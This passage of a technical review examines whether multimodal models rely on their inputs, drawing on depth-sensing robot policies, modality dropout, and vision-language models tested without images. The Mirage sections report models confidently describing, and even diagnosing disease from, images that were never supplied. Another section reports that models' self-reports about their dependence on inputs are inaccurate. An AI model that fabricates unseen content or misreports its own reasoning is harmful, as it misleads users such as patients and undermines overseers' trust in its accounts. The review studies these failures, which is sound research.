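| Reliance by blank test, with holes | 4.7 | 2.7 | 17.9 | 2.8 |
| Reliance by swap test, no holes | 8.1 | 29.8 | 33.2 | 14.5 |
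| Reliance by swap test, with holes | 1.9 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Depth without holes added about 10 points on the picking task. When the depth had holes, no policy did significantly better than its colour-only counterpart. Noise mattered much less than holes. At 20 times the camera's real noise level, hole-free depth still added between 5.6 and 11.0 points on that task.

The best evidence comes from comparing policies trained with and without holes in the depth input, because they share the same architecture. Success was 8.1 to 12.9 points lower with holes, and all four differences were statistically significant. The benefit of adding depth to colour is harder to interpret, because a depth branch changes the network even when it carries no information. Feeding that branch a constant value changed success by between −7.1 and +9.1 points.

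The blank test overstated how much the policies used the content of the depth maps. It set every pixel to the frame's median depth and marked them all as valid, which created a flat map unlike any in training. With this map, the success of picking policies trained without holes fell to 25 to 42 points below the colour-only level. A policy that coped well with losing depth would have fallen only to that level, so about three-quarters of the measured reliance reflects a poor response to the blank map.

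A swapped depth map resembles the ones seen in training, but it can still mislead a policy that relies on it. This is probably why swapping lowered the scores of DINOv2 and MoGe-2 by more than the 10 points that depth had added. The two tests lead to different conclusions about the MoGe-2 policy trained with holes. Blanking lowered its score by 17.9 points, which suggests that it still used depth, but swapping lowered it by only 2.4.

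### Filling the holes and changing the mask

The holes could also have caused the low reliance and lack of benefit by making the depth maps useless. To test this, Rasool and colleagues trained new picking policies, varying the holes and the mask separately. They either left the holes empty or filled each one with the nearest valid value, and the mask either marked the holes or marked every pixel as valid. The table lists results for ResNet-18, DINOv2 and MoGe-2, in that order.

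| Holes | Mask | Reliance by blank test | Benefit of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Marks the holes | 4.7, 2.7, 17.9 | −1.3, 1.8, 0.3 |
| Filled | Marks the holes | 5.3, 4.4, 23.2 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Empty | All valid | 16.0, 22.9, 56.6 | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Filled | All valid | Close to the hole-free values | 7.1, 7.4, 10.6 |

Filling the holes with values copied from elsewhere in the map and marking them as valid restored most of the benefit. Copying adds no information about the scene, so the damaged maps must already have held enough information to help, and the original policies did not use it.

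The policies that received filled maps with an accurate mask had the same depth values as the successful ones. They could have done just as well by ignoring the mask, but they learned to ignore the depth instead, even though the data contained the information they needed.

Rasool and colleagues suggest that policies stop relying on depth when the mask marks part of every frame as missing, but they didn't look inside the networks to check. The mask may instead have been a distraction, since its holes changed position at random in every frame. A single small encoder processed both the depth values and the mask, so a network that learned to suppress the changing mask might have suppressed the depth values too.

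In the two-input example, a flag made it possible for the model to adapt, but that model also trains on complete examples, where using x1 reduces the error. The policies in this experiment never received a complete depth map from the wrist camera, so they had no chance to learn how useful one would be.

### Holes that appear or vanish only at deployment

Restoring an input tests whether a model has adapted to gaps, because an adapted model should use the input again once it is complete. Rasool and colleagues gave complete depth maps to policies trained on depth maps with holes. In 26 cases, success changed by at most 4.1 points, and none of the changes was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The policies had learned to do without depth and continued to do so when the maps were complete.

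Policies trained on hole-free depth depended on it too much to cope with gaps. Holes covering just 0.5% of the image cut success by 3.6 to 10.1 points, and holes covering 2% cut it by 10.9 to 28.4. At the real camera's hole rate, the MoGe-2 policy did 27.1 points worse than a policy that had never had depth, and the DINOv2 policy did 14.2 points worse. Policies trained with holes neglected depth instead, so neither kind of training led to good adaptation.

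These results come from simulation, with square holes scattered at random. Real holes tend to form larger patches that stay on the same surfaces. Rasool and colleagues found no significant difference when they arranged the holes as they appear in a real camera's images, but they tested this at a hole rate where the policies already made little use of depth.

### Hiding the stronger input

The effect of dropout depends largely on which input the developer hides. Wei and colleagues' method hides only the stronger input. During training, it estimates the probability the model would assign to the right answer from each input's contribution alone. When one input's probability is higher, the method hides that input's features at random, and does so more often when the gap is larger.

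On CREMA-D, a set of clips of people speaking with different emotions, the method raised accuracy with complete input from 66.9% to 75.1%. Sound alone gave 61.4% and images alone 50.9%. Accuracy on three other data sets rose by 1.4 to 4.0 points. On one of them, VGGSound, Wei and colleagues also tested the image encoder separately and found it had improved, so the method helped the network learn from its weaker input.

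Hiding inputs during training may not be the reason accuracy improves. Wei and colleagues' second method reached 74.6% on CREMA-D without hiding any inputs. It reduces the size of the training updates for the stronger input and adds random noise to them. The gain seems to come mainly from letting the model learn more from the weaker input.

Wu and colleagues report a more extreme case. They paired a grey image of a handwritten digit with a coloured one, where the colour predicted the digit well in training but poorly in testing. Ordinary training gave 45% accuracy, although a network with only the grey image reached 99%. Adding training steps that cut off information between the branches at random, modelled on modality dropout, raised accuracy to 74%. Choosing those steps to favour the input the network learned from more slowly raised it to 91%. For hand gestures, the targeted method changed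 accuracy only from 79.8% to 80.2%, less than the variation between runs. The colour video neglected in that task may have contained little extra information.

*ShapKO* (Nizam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hides inputs more often the higher their Shapley values. The method was tested on detecting prostate cancer from three types of MRI scan. With all three scans, the AUROC was 0.831 without dropout, 0.840 with the same fixed dropout rate for every scan and 0.887 with ShapKO. Leaving out the weakest scan type lowered ShapKO's score only to 0.878, so that scan still added little. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better use of the other two.

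When a model trained with dropout is more accurate, dropout may not be the main reason. In *When More Modalities Hurt*, Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a network to diagnose faults in truck engines from technicians' notes and fault codes. Its accuracy was 65.3% with notes alone, 67.9% with both inputs, and 68.8% with both inputs and dropout. From the 3.5-point gain between the first and last of these, they conclude that dropout forced the network to use its weaker inputs. But adding the fault codes accounts for 2.6 points of that gain and dropout for only 0.9. Even the full gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

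### How often to hide an input

The number of complete examples left in training also matters. The speech recogniser that lost most of its benefit from video had gaps in every training example, as did the robot policies that neglected depth. *MGPC* (2026), which uses images and text to help complete partial 3D scans, tested dropout rates from 0 to 100%. Performance improved up to 50% and then declined. *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization* (2025) raised average accuracy from 57.43% to 58.88% with a fixed rate of 50%, and to 59.48% with a rate that changed in response to training.

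The best dropout rate depends on which score the developer uses to judge the model. In *AffectVerse* (2026), missing inputs lowered an emotion-recognition model's score by 5.12 points when it was trained without dropout. A dropout rate of 15% made that decline 63% smaller, but lowered the score with complete input by 0.57 points. At 30%, missing inputs lowered the score by only 0.66 points, but the score with complete input was 1.95 points lower than without dropout.

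If all these figures are on the same scale, the score with missing inputs was 2.66 points higher than without dropout at the 15% rate and 2.51 points higher at the 30% rate, so doubling the rate didn't make the model better at coping with missing inputs. The gap is smaller at 30% only because the model did worse when nothing was missing, so the gap alone makes 30% look like the better rate.

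## What does a correct answer without the image show?

Large vision-language models often answer a question about an image correctly without the image. This shows only that the model could reach the answer from the text, from its background knowledge or by luck. It does not show that the model ignores images, because the same model may still depend on the image when it has one. In the two-input example, the adapting model does almost as well without x1 as with it, but its error triples when a tester swaps x1.

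### Describing images that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, first tested whether models detect that an image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the absent image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers often add to benchmark questions, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect.

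Answering as if a missing image were present could do harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent images in five medical fields, 200 times each. The model often declined or answered "normal", but overall it diagnosed disease more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive such a diagnosis without learning that the model never saw the picture.

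The researchers then ran four models that were at the frontier in late 2025 on six benchmarks, with and without the images, and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This share ranged from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

This result is mainly evidence about the data. For many of these questions, the text supplies much of what the image would, at least to a model with broad background knowledge. The images were still informative, since accuracy fell without them. The result doesn't show that the models ignore images, because the test never changed an image that a model had received. Asadi and colleagues write, "We do not claim that models never use images".

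### A text-only model that beat radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a language model that cannot process images, on multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The questions came from ReXVQA, which has about 573,000 in its training set, and the X-rays were removed. On held-out test questions, the model outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The original Qwen model came out a year before ReXVQA, so it's unlikely to have memorised the answers.

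A model with no access to images can't be ignoring them or adapting to their loss, so its success must come from the data, evidently from regularities in the wording of the questions and the answer options that predict the right answer. The X-rays could still be informative, because the experiment didn't compare this model with a similar one trained with them.

The comparison with radiologists is weak evidence of skill in reading X-rays. The model was trained on more than half a million questions from the same source, so it could have learned patterns specific to those questions. Such patterns would not help a doctor with a new patient's X-ray, because the doctor has no answer options to choose from.

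### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 without images, giving it either the question alone or the question with an added instruction that acknowledged there was no image and told the model to guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

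The instruction works like a missing-input flag. The model responded to the absence, as in adaptation, but the change made it less accurate. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from obvious clues, while one that acts as though it has an image also uses subtler patterns in the questions. They acknowledge that they didn't examine the model's internals to check this.

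A model may also score lower because it declines to answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 diagnostic questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Without images, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on them, far below the 20% expected from random guessing, because it often refused to answer. Refusing was arguably the best response, but it counts as an error. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers would show how much of the drop in GPT-5.1's accuracy came from refusals.

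Whatever the cause, the choice of prompt matters to benchmark designers, who often ask a model to guess without the image to find and remove questions that don't need it. If models do worse when told to guess, this check will miss some of those questions.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A ratio of accuracies gives a model credit for luck. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and tosses a coin without them keeps two-thirds of its accuracy, although it has learned nothing from the text. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, therefore subtract the score expected from random guessing:

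chance-corrected retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

A value of 1 means the model does as well without the image as with it, and 0 means the model does no better than chance without the image. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Chance-corrected retention |
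|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Without images, the model keeps a larger share of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse than on BLINK, although the raw ratios are almost equal. Many BLINK questions have few options, so guessing alone gives 37.7%. The model scores about 12 points above that level with images and about 3 points above it without them. On MathVerse, it scores about 20 points above chance with images and 13 without. The 95% confidence intervals for the chance-corrected ratios, 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK and 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse, don't overlap.

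The correction depends on choosing the right chance level. On HallusionBench, whose answers are yes or no, the model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. Retention is 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if it is set to 50%. The ratio also becomes unstable when a model barely beats chance with the image. InternVL3-9B, another open model, scored 29.4% on one set of questions where chance was 26.8%, and its retention was −2.4, with a confidence interval from −18 to 6.5.

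The averages of 70% to 80% in *Mirage* aren't corrected for chance. We can make that correction for some of the models on three benchmarks, because the paper lists how many questions they answered correctly without images. In the next table, the assumed chance level is 20% for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams), which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

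| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Raw ratio | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
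| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

By this measure, GPT-5.1 achieved about half of its above-chance accuracy from the text alone, and Gemini 3 Pro about a third or less. The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them on every benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

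Questions without answer options are harder to guess correctly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words. In October 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%.

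Even that 6.6% seems to be mostly luck. GPT-6 Astra answered each question three times without the images and videos, and it got only four of the 522 right all three times. Its correct answers were mostly to questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up supporting details. If it had tossed a coin on about one question in eight and failed the rest, it would have had the same average and got about nine questions right all three times, so four is no more than luck would produce. GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model than those in *Mirage*, so its low score suggests that high scores without images depend heavily on how a benchmark's authors write the questions.

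### Answering without the image and still using it

Gu and colleagues show that a model can do well without images and still rely on them when they are available. On their 175 questions, GPT-5 scored 37.7% without images, above the 20% chance level, and 66.3% with them. They then replaced the wrong answer options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20.0%, so its earlier success had depended on recognising familiar sets of options. With images, its accuracy rose to 90.9%. If GPT-5 had been answering from the options alone in both conditions, its accuracy with images should have fallen too.

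In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that fitted a different option, which became the new correct answer. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the replacements. They attribute the drop to shallow learned associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images couldn't average more than 50% over the two versions. GPT-5 averaged 67.5%, so the images must have affected its answers to at least a third of the questions. It still got almost half of the questions wrong with the new images, perhaps because the text favoured the original answer, or because some of the new images were harder to interpret, a possibility Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

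The remedy that *Mirage* proposes also provides evidence that models use images. It removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on these questions with the images. It had got all of them wrong without the images, so it would have scored zero if it had ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers.

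The corresponding figure for MicroVQA was 15.4%, below chance, but such figures aren't a fair measure of a model's visual ability. The method keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer, so the remaining set is harder than average. It also deletes many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the text contains no clues. Asadi and colleagues say that the scores should be used only to compare the models whose answers determined the deletions.

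A model can also need an image but use little of its detail. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether a certain object is in a photograph. Without the photograph, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 96% to 50%, which is chance, and the other models' accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%. But when the researchers deleted a random 75% of the units in which the language model receives the photograph, accuracy hardly changed in the four models they tried.

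They also blacked out the object in photographs where the right answer had been "yes". Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the intact photographs. The black patch kept the object's outline, and when the whole rectangle around the object was covered, the figure fell to 74%. When the researchers used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene was often enough to suggest the object. The gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shrank in all these tests, so the edits affected the models, but often not enough to change their answer.

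### One question, two images

Asking the same question about two images can show whether a model uses vision, just as giving a robot two different instructions in the same scene can show whether it uses language. Ye and colleagues built such image pairs from plots of labelled points. In one plot, the lowest point is at (−1, −1). In the other, that point is at (6, −1) and everything else is the same. If the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, the correct answer is −1 for the first plot and 6 for the second.

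The model gets credit for a pair only if both of its answers are right:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

A model that ignores the image and always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer for both plots, so its pair accuracy is zero, though its ordinary accuracy could still be 50%. If the model instead chooses its answers at random, it can get some pairs right by chance. If it gives one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, it gets both plots right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

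Accuracy without images can be much lower on paired images than on ordinary benchmarks. On free-form questions from a public training set, the open model Gemma 3 kept 73% of its accuracy without images and InternVL3-9B kept 48%. On 600 pairs of plots, both models got none of the pairs right without images. With images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 45.5% of the pairs right and its 7-billion-parameter version got 76.8%.

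A high pair accuracy shows that a model can use images when it has to, but not that it relies on them for questions it can answer from the text. The pairs also need checking for accidental clues. For a related set of plots, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as file size to make sure the classifiers couldn't tell the two versions apart.

### Learning from images and using them

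A model that improves after training on images may not have learned from the images. Ye and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with the real diagrams, written captions, a plain grey image, or nothing in place of the diagrams. Then they tested each copy with and without the real diagrams. Before training, the model scored 17.5% with diagrams and 6.8% without. The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

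| Shown in training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Captions | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Grey images | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training on grey images produced 52% as much improvement as training on real diagrams, and 78% as much in the 7-billion-parameter model. Yet the improvement nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the diagrams at test time, so the model trained on grey images was using the diagrams in the test, although it couldn't have learned anything from diagrams during this training. It could already read them to some extent, and may have become better at reasoning about what it read. Grey images produced about the same share of the gain on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer, so the model didn't just learn to present its answers properly.

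Removing the diagrams at test time shows whether a model's answers depend on them. To see whether the diagrams caused the improvement from training, researchers can compare a model trained on the real images with one trained on grey images. A model that does well after training on grey images isn't a text-only reference of the kind described earlier, because it had already learned to process images before the experiment began.

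Ye and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the plots, whose questions are almost impossible to answer correctly without the image. After 30 training steps with real images, accuracy on plots denser than any in training rose from 42.5% to 74.0%. With grey images, it hardly rose. Training with grey images had little chance of working because the model was almost never right and so received few rewards. The contrast with geometry therefore supports the researchers' main argument, that a model learns to use the image when it can't get the reward any other way.

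Another version of the experiment kept the plots but added a caption that often gave away the answer. The model earned almost as much reward in training as before, but when it later answered from the plots alone, its accuracy had risen by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 when it was trained without captions. Including an image in every training example was not enough to make the model learn from it.

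Benchmark scores can rise while a model gets worse at using images. In two longer training runs on geometry problems with real diagrams, which also trained the image encoder, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while its pair accuracy on the plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

### Do models picture an image that isn't there?

All the tests so far compare answers. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the mirage effect inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while an image was present. They first ran every question with and without its image and labelled the response given with the image:

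- **Mirage-like:** both responses give the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
- **Not mirage-like:** the response without the image says that the model is unsure or can't answer.
- **Ambiguous:** the model answers confidently without the image, but its answer or wording differs. They left these cases out.

To stop a classifier from learning which topics go with which label, they had another model reword each question four times. They then trained linear probes on pairs with the same image and nearly the same question, where one wording produced a mirage-like response and the other didn't. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of a simple classifier that sees only the words. Chance is 50%.

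| Model | Benchmark | Words only | Activations with the image | Change in activations when the image is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

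The activations contain some information about the label, though in two of the six rows the probe scores only 1 to 3 points higher than the word classifier. The high figures in the last column are less impressive than they look because the label depends on whether the responses with and without the image are alike, and the probe's input is the difference between activations that the researchers recorded partly over those same responses. Similar responses tend to produce similar activations, so the probe may largely be recovering the rule that defined the label.

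The labels don't show whether a response ignored the image. If the text and the image point to the same answer, a model that uses the image will still give that answer with and without it, and its response will be labeled mirage-like. The other label depends on whether the model expresses uncertainty when it has no image. The probes may therefore measure how readily a model answers a particular wording without an image, rather than whether it uses an image when it has one.

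Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that the mirage effect has two forms. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms a false image internally and answers as though it could see that image. If so, removing textual clues from a benchmark would deal with only the first form.

Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. They measured how much a question's text helps the model:

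Prior Harnessing Index = log P(correct answer, given the question) − log P(correct answer, given only "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, which asks about medical scans. On VQA-RAD, the text made the correct answer less likely. Another model judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the models are inventing images on VQA-RAD, since the text can't provide the answer.

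That doesn't follow, because a mirage-like response doesn't have to be correct. A model that always says "no" when asked whether a scan shows a disease would give the same answers with and without the scan, without having to picture anything. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the division as a hypothesis and say they have no causal evidence for it. Researchers could test it causally by removing the direction that a probe has found from the model's activations while an image is present, and checking whether the answers then follow the image more closely.

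### Can a model tell us which inputs it needs?

Asking the model would be simpler than any of these tests. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, checked whether such self-reports can be trusted. They gave ten vision-language models one of two inputs and asked each model for its answer, the answer it would give if it also had the missing input, and whether its current input was sufficient. Then they supplied the missing input and compared the model's actual answer with its prediction. Ten models, four tasks and two choices of which input to withhold gave 80 settings.

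The tasks differ in how their inputs relate. In one, the model names a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. Two tasks from the IsoBench benchmark give the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture, so each input makes the other redundant. The last asks about a driving scene filmed by six cameras, which the researchers split into two groups of three.

In 78 of the 80 settings, supplying the missing input changed the answer more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. The next table gives medians, with the first two columns of figures covering all ten models and the last two covering the eight open models, which the researchers used to check the effect of the prompt.

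| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes | Actual changes, same plain prompt | Changes caused by the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Odd or even functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Maximum flow in a network | 0.0% | 34.4% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 26.2% | 19.0% |

The prompt matters because it differs within the main comparison. The models made their predictions under a prompt that asked for a self-report, but gave their final answers under a plain prompt that asked only for the answer. When Javadov and colleagues used the plain prompt on both sides of the comparison, the actual changes were still much larger than predicted.

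However, the last column suggests that many of the changes had little to do with the content of the missing input. Switching between the two prompts without changing the input altered almost as many answers as supplying the missing input did. The film task is especially sensitive because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change. The models clearly underestimated how easily their answers would change, but they may have been less wrong about how much information the missing input would add. Supplying a poster from a different film would show how many answers change when the new input contains nothing useful.

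The wording of the self-report prompt also affected the predictions. The original prompt stated that repeating the answer was the expected response if the missing input would add nothing. The researchers tried four other wordings on two of the larger open models. Removing that statement raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, less than half the actual 68.8%. Across the four wordings, the models predicted too little change in 52 of 64 settings, the right amount in eight and too much in four.

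The two inputs in the IsoBench tasks contain the same information, so predicting no change was reasonable as far as the data went. But the models couldn't read both inputs equally well. With plain prompts, they did better with the text alone than with the picture alone in 19 of 20 cases, by a median of 13.7 points on the function task and 31.6 points on the network task. An input that adds no information can still help a model that reads the other input poorly.

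Models were more reliable when they said that their input was insufficient. In a typical setting on the film task, supplying the missing input changed 77.6% of the answers that came with this warning. But the model had given the warning for only 13.9% of all the answers that changed. That share was 58.6% on the driving task, and its median on the two IsoBench tasks was zero. Lan and colleagues found a similar reluctance when they added "unknown" as a possible answer. Two of their seven models chose it about 80% of the time when noise covered most of the image, but never when there was no image.

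Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each one alone. On the film task, the models' replies implied that neither input alone would have been enough in 14.3% of cases, but the figure was 38.0% when the researchers tested each input separately. On the network task, the replies implied that either input alone would have been enough in 88.3% of cases, compared with 54.6% in the tests.

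The models' accounts were more accurate about where the evidence was. In the driving task, human annotations identify the camera that shows the answer. When a model's account pointed to a single group of cameras, it was the right group 97.3% of the time. When the researchers inferred the decisive group from the answers the model gave when shown each group alone, they were right 86.9% of the time. A model may therefore correctly identify where the relevant evidence is and still wrongly predict how its answer would change without it.

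## Which combination of tests separates the explanations?

No single score can separate the three explanations, but five comparisons together usually narrow them down:

1. Check that accuracy has room to fall. If 84% of the correct answers are "no", a model that scores 85% is only one point above a model that always says "no", so its inputs account for very little of its accuracy.
2. Train a reference model without the input. If the complete model does no better, try other training methods and positive controls before deciding that the input has nothing to offer.
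3. Swap the input between examples, and count changed answers as well as changes in accuracy.
4. Remove the input, set the missing-input flag, and compare the score with the reference's.
5. Measure how strongly the other inputs affect the output with the input present and with it absent, and compare both figures with the reference's.

The swap and the removal need no training, so a tester may want to run them first, but their results are hard to interpret without the reference. Retraining can't replace the removal test, though, because it doesn't show what the model already in use will do, as *Loud or Silent?* (2026) points out for a heart model that combines electrocardiograms with ultrasound.

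Some audits pair a test of the trained model with a measure of the data that takes less compute. *VT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that combines images with tables, divides the error of an image-only model by that of a table-only model. This ratio compares how well each input predicts on its own, so it can make a redundant input look valuable.

*SIGMA* (2026) shows one way to count changed answers in the swap test. Its system estimates the severity of depression from interviews. The paper exchanges one input among 56 participants and reports the percentage whose predicted score changed, averaged over five training runs.

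The tests also need checking. *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis* (Zhao, Yue and Wang, 2026) pairs every removal with a sham edit, which makes the same change to the prompt's format but keeps the evidence. If the sham edit also changes the answer, the format change may be responsible. The paper also confirms that each removal affects tasks known to need the input.

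A more basic check is whether the change reached the model. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) first credited part of an improvement to speech transcripts, then found that the software had never inserted the transcripts on two of the three data sets.

The next table lists the main patterns. "Equal" means equal within a margin that the tester chose in advance.

| Complete input, against the reference | Accuracy after a swap | Removed and flagged, against the reference | Effect of the other inputs | Conclusion |
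|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Falls | Equal | Moves to the reference's level | Uses the input and adapts to its loss |
| Better | Falls | Equal | Same throughout, as in the reference | Uses the input, and has nothing to adapt to |
| Better | Falls | Worse | Stays short of the reference's level | Uses the input and does not fully adapt |
| Better | Falls | Worse | Moves to the reference's level | Adapts, but the removal causes other errors |
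| Equal | Falls | Equal | Moves to the reference's level | Uses the input without measurable benefit, and adapts |
| Equal | Falls | Worse | Stays short of the reference's level | Relies on the input without measurable benefit, and does not fully adapt |
| Equal, though another model does better | Unchanged | Equal | Same throughout | Ignores a useful input |
| Equal, and no other model does better | Unchanged | Equal | Same throughout | Does not rely on the input; cannot tell whether the input is uninformative |
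| Both near the score of a model with no inputs | Any | Any | Any | Cannot tell |
| Too uncertain to call better or equal | Any | Any | Any | Cannot tell how useful the input is |

### An audit of three models

Suppose a tester audits three models, P, Q and R. P and Q do the same task and were trained on the same data, while R does a different task. On both tasks, always giving the most common answer scores 50%.

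| Model | Retrained reference | Complete input | Removed and flagged | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85 | 90 | 84 | 62 |
| Q | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| R | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Without the input, the three models are almost indistinguishable.

With complete input, P scores 5 points above the reference, so the input is useful. Swapping the input lowers P's score by 28 points, so P relies on it, though part of that drop comes from wrong values pushing P toward wrong answers. Removing the input lowers the score by only 6 points, which takes away the 5-point benefit and leaves P 1 point below the reference.

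P therefore copes well with the loss, but these scores don't prove that it adapts. If the inputs contributed independently to the answer, P could score 84 while using the others exactly as before. Suppose a fixed change in another input moves P's output by 1.0 when the audited input is present and by 1.8 when it is absent, and moves the reference's output by 1.9. P's response has then grown by 0.8, which is 89% of the 0.9 needed to match the reference, so P does adapt. If all three figures were 1.0, P would not need to adapt to match the reference.

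Q scores 85 with both the correct input and the wrong one. These scores alone don't show whether the input is useless or Q fails to use it. But P gained 5 points from the same input after training on the same data, so the input is useful. Q therefore ignores it, unless a count of changed answers shows that gains and losses cancelled out. Q loses one point when the input is removed, which could be noise or a reaction to the blank.

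R has the same flat scores as Q, but no model like P exists for its task. Suppose the developers have tried several training methods and none beats 85. Then R's accuracy doesn't depend on the input's content, and none of the methods tried benefits measurably from it. If conditions stay the same, the developers could reasonably do without the sensor.

This doesn't establish that the input is uninformative. The network might need more examples to learn to use it, as with Ma and Narayanan's digit sums, or the input might matter only in unfamiliar conditions, as instructions did for robots in SimplerEnv. Planting a signal worth 5 points would show whether the network could have learned to use one of similar value that was about as hard to learn. R's scores also don't show whether R could adapt to losing the input, because R never depended on it.

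A real audit can be inconclusive because it lacks a reference for comparison. Lin compared a vision-language model with an audio-visual one on 9,129 questions from MUSIC-AVQA, a benchmark about videos of musical performances. The audio-visual model scored 15.1 points higher, but it kept 92% of that lead with the soundtrack silenced and 69% with the soundtrack of another video. Silence therefore lowered its score by about 1.2 points and the wrong soundtrack by about 4.7.

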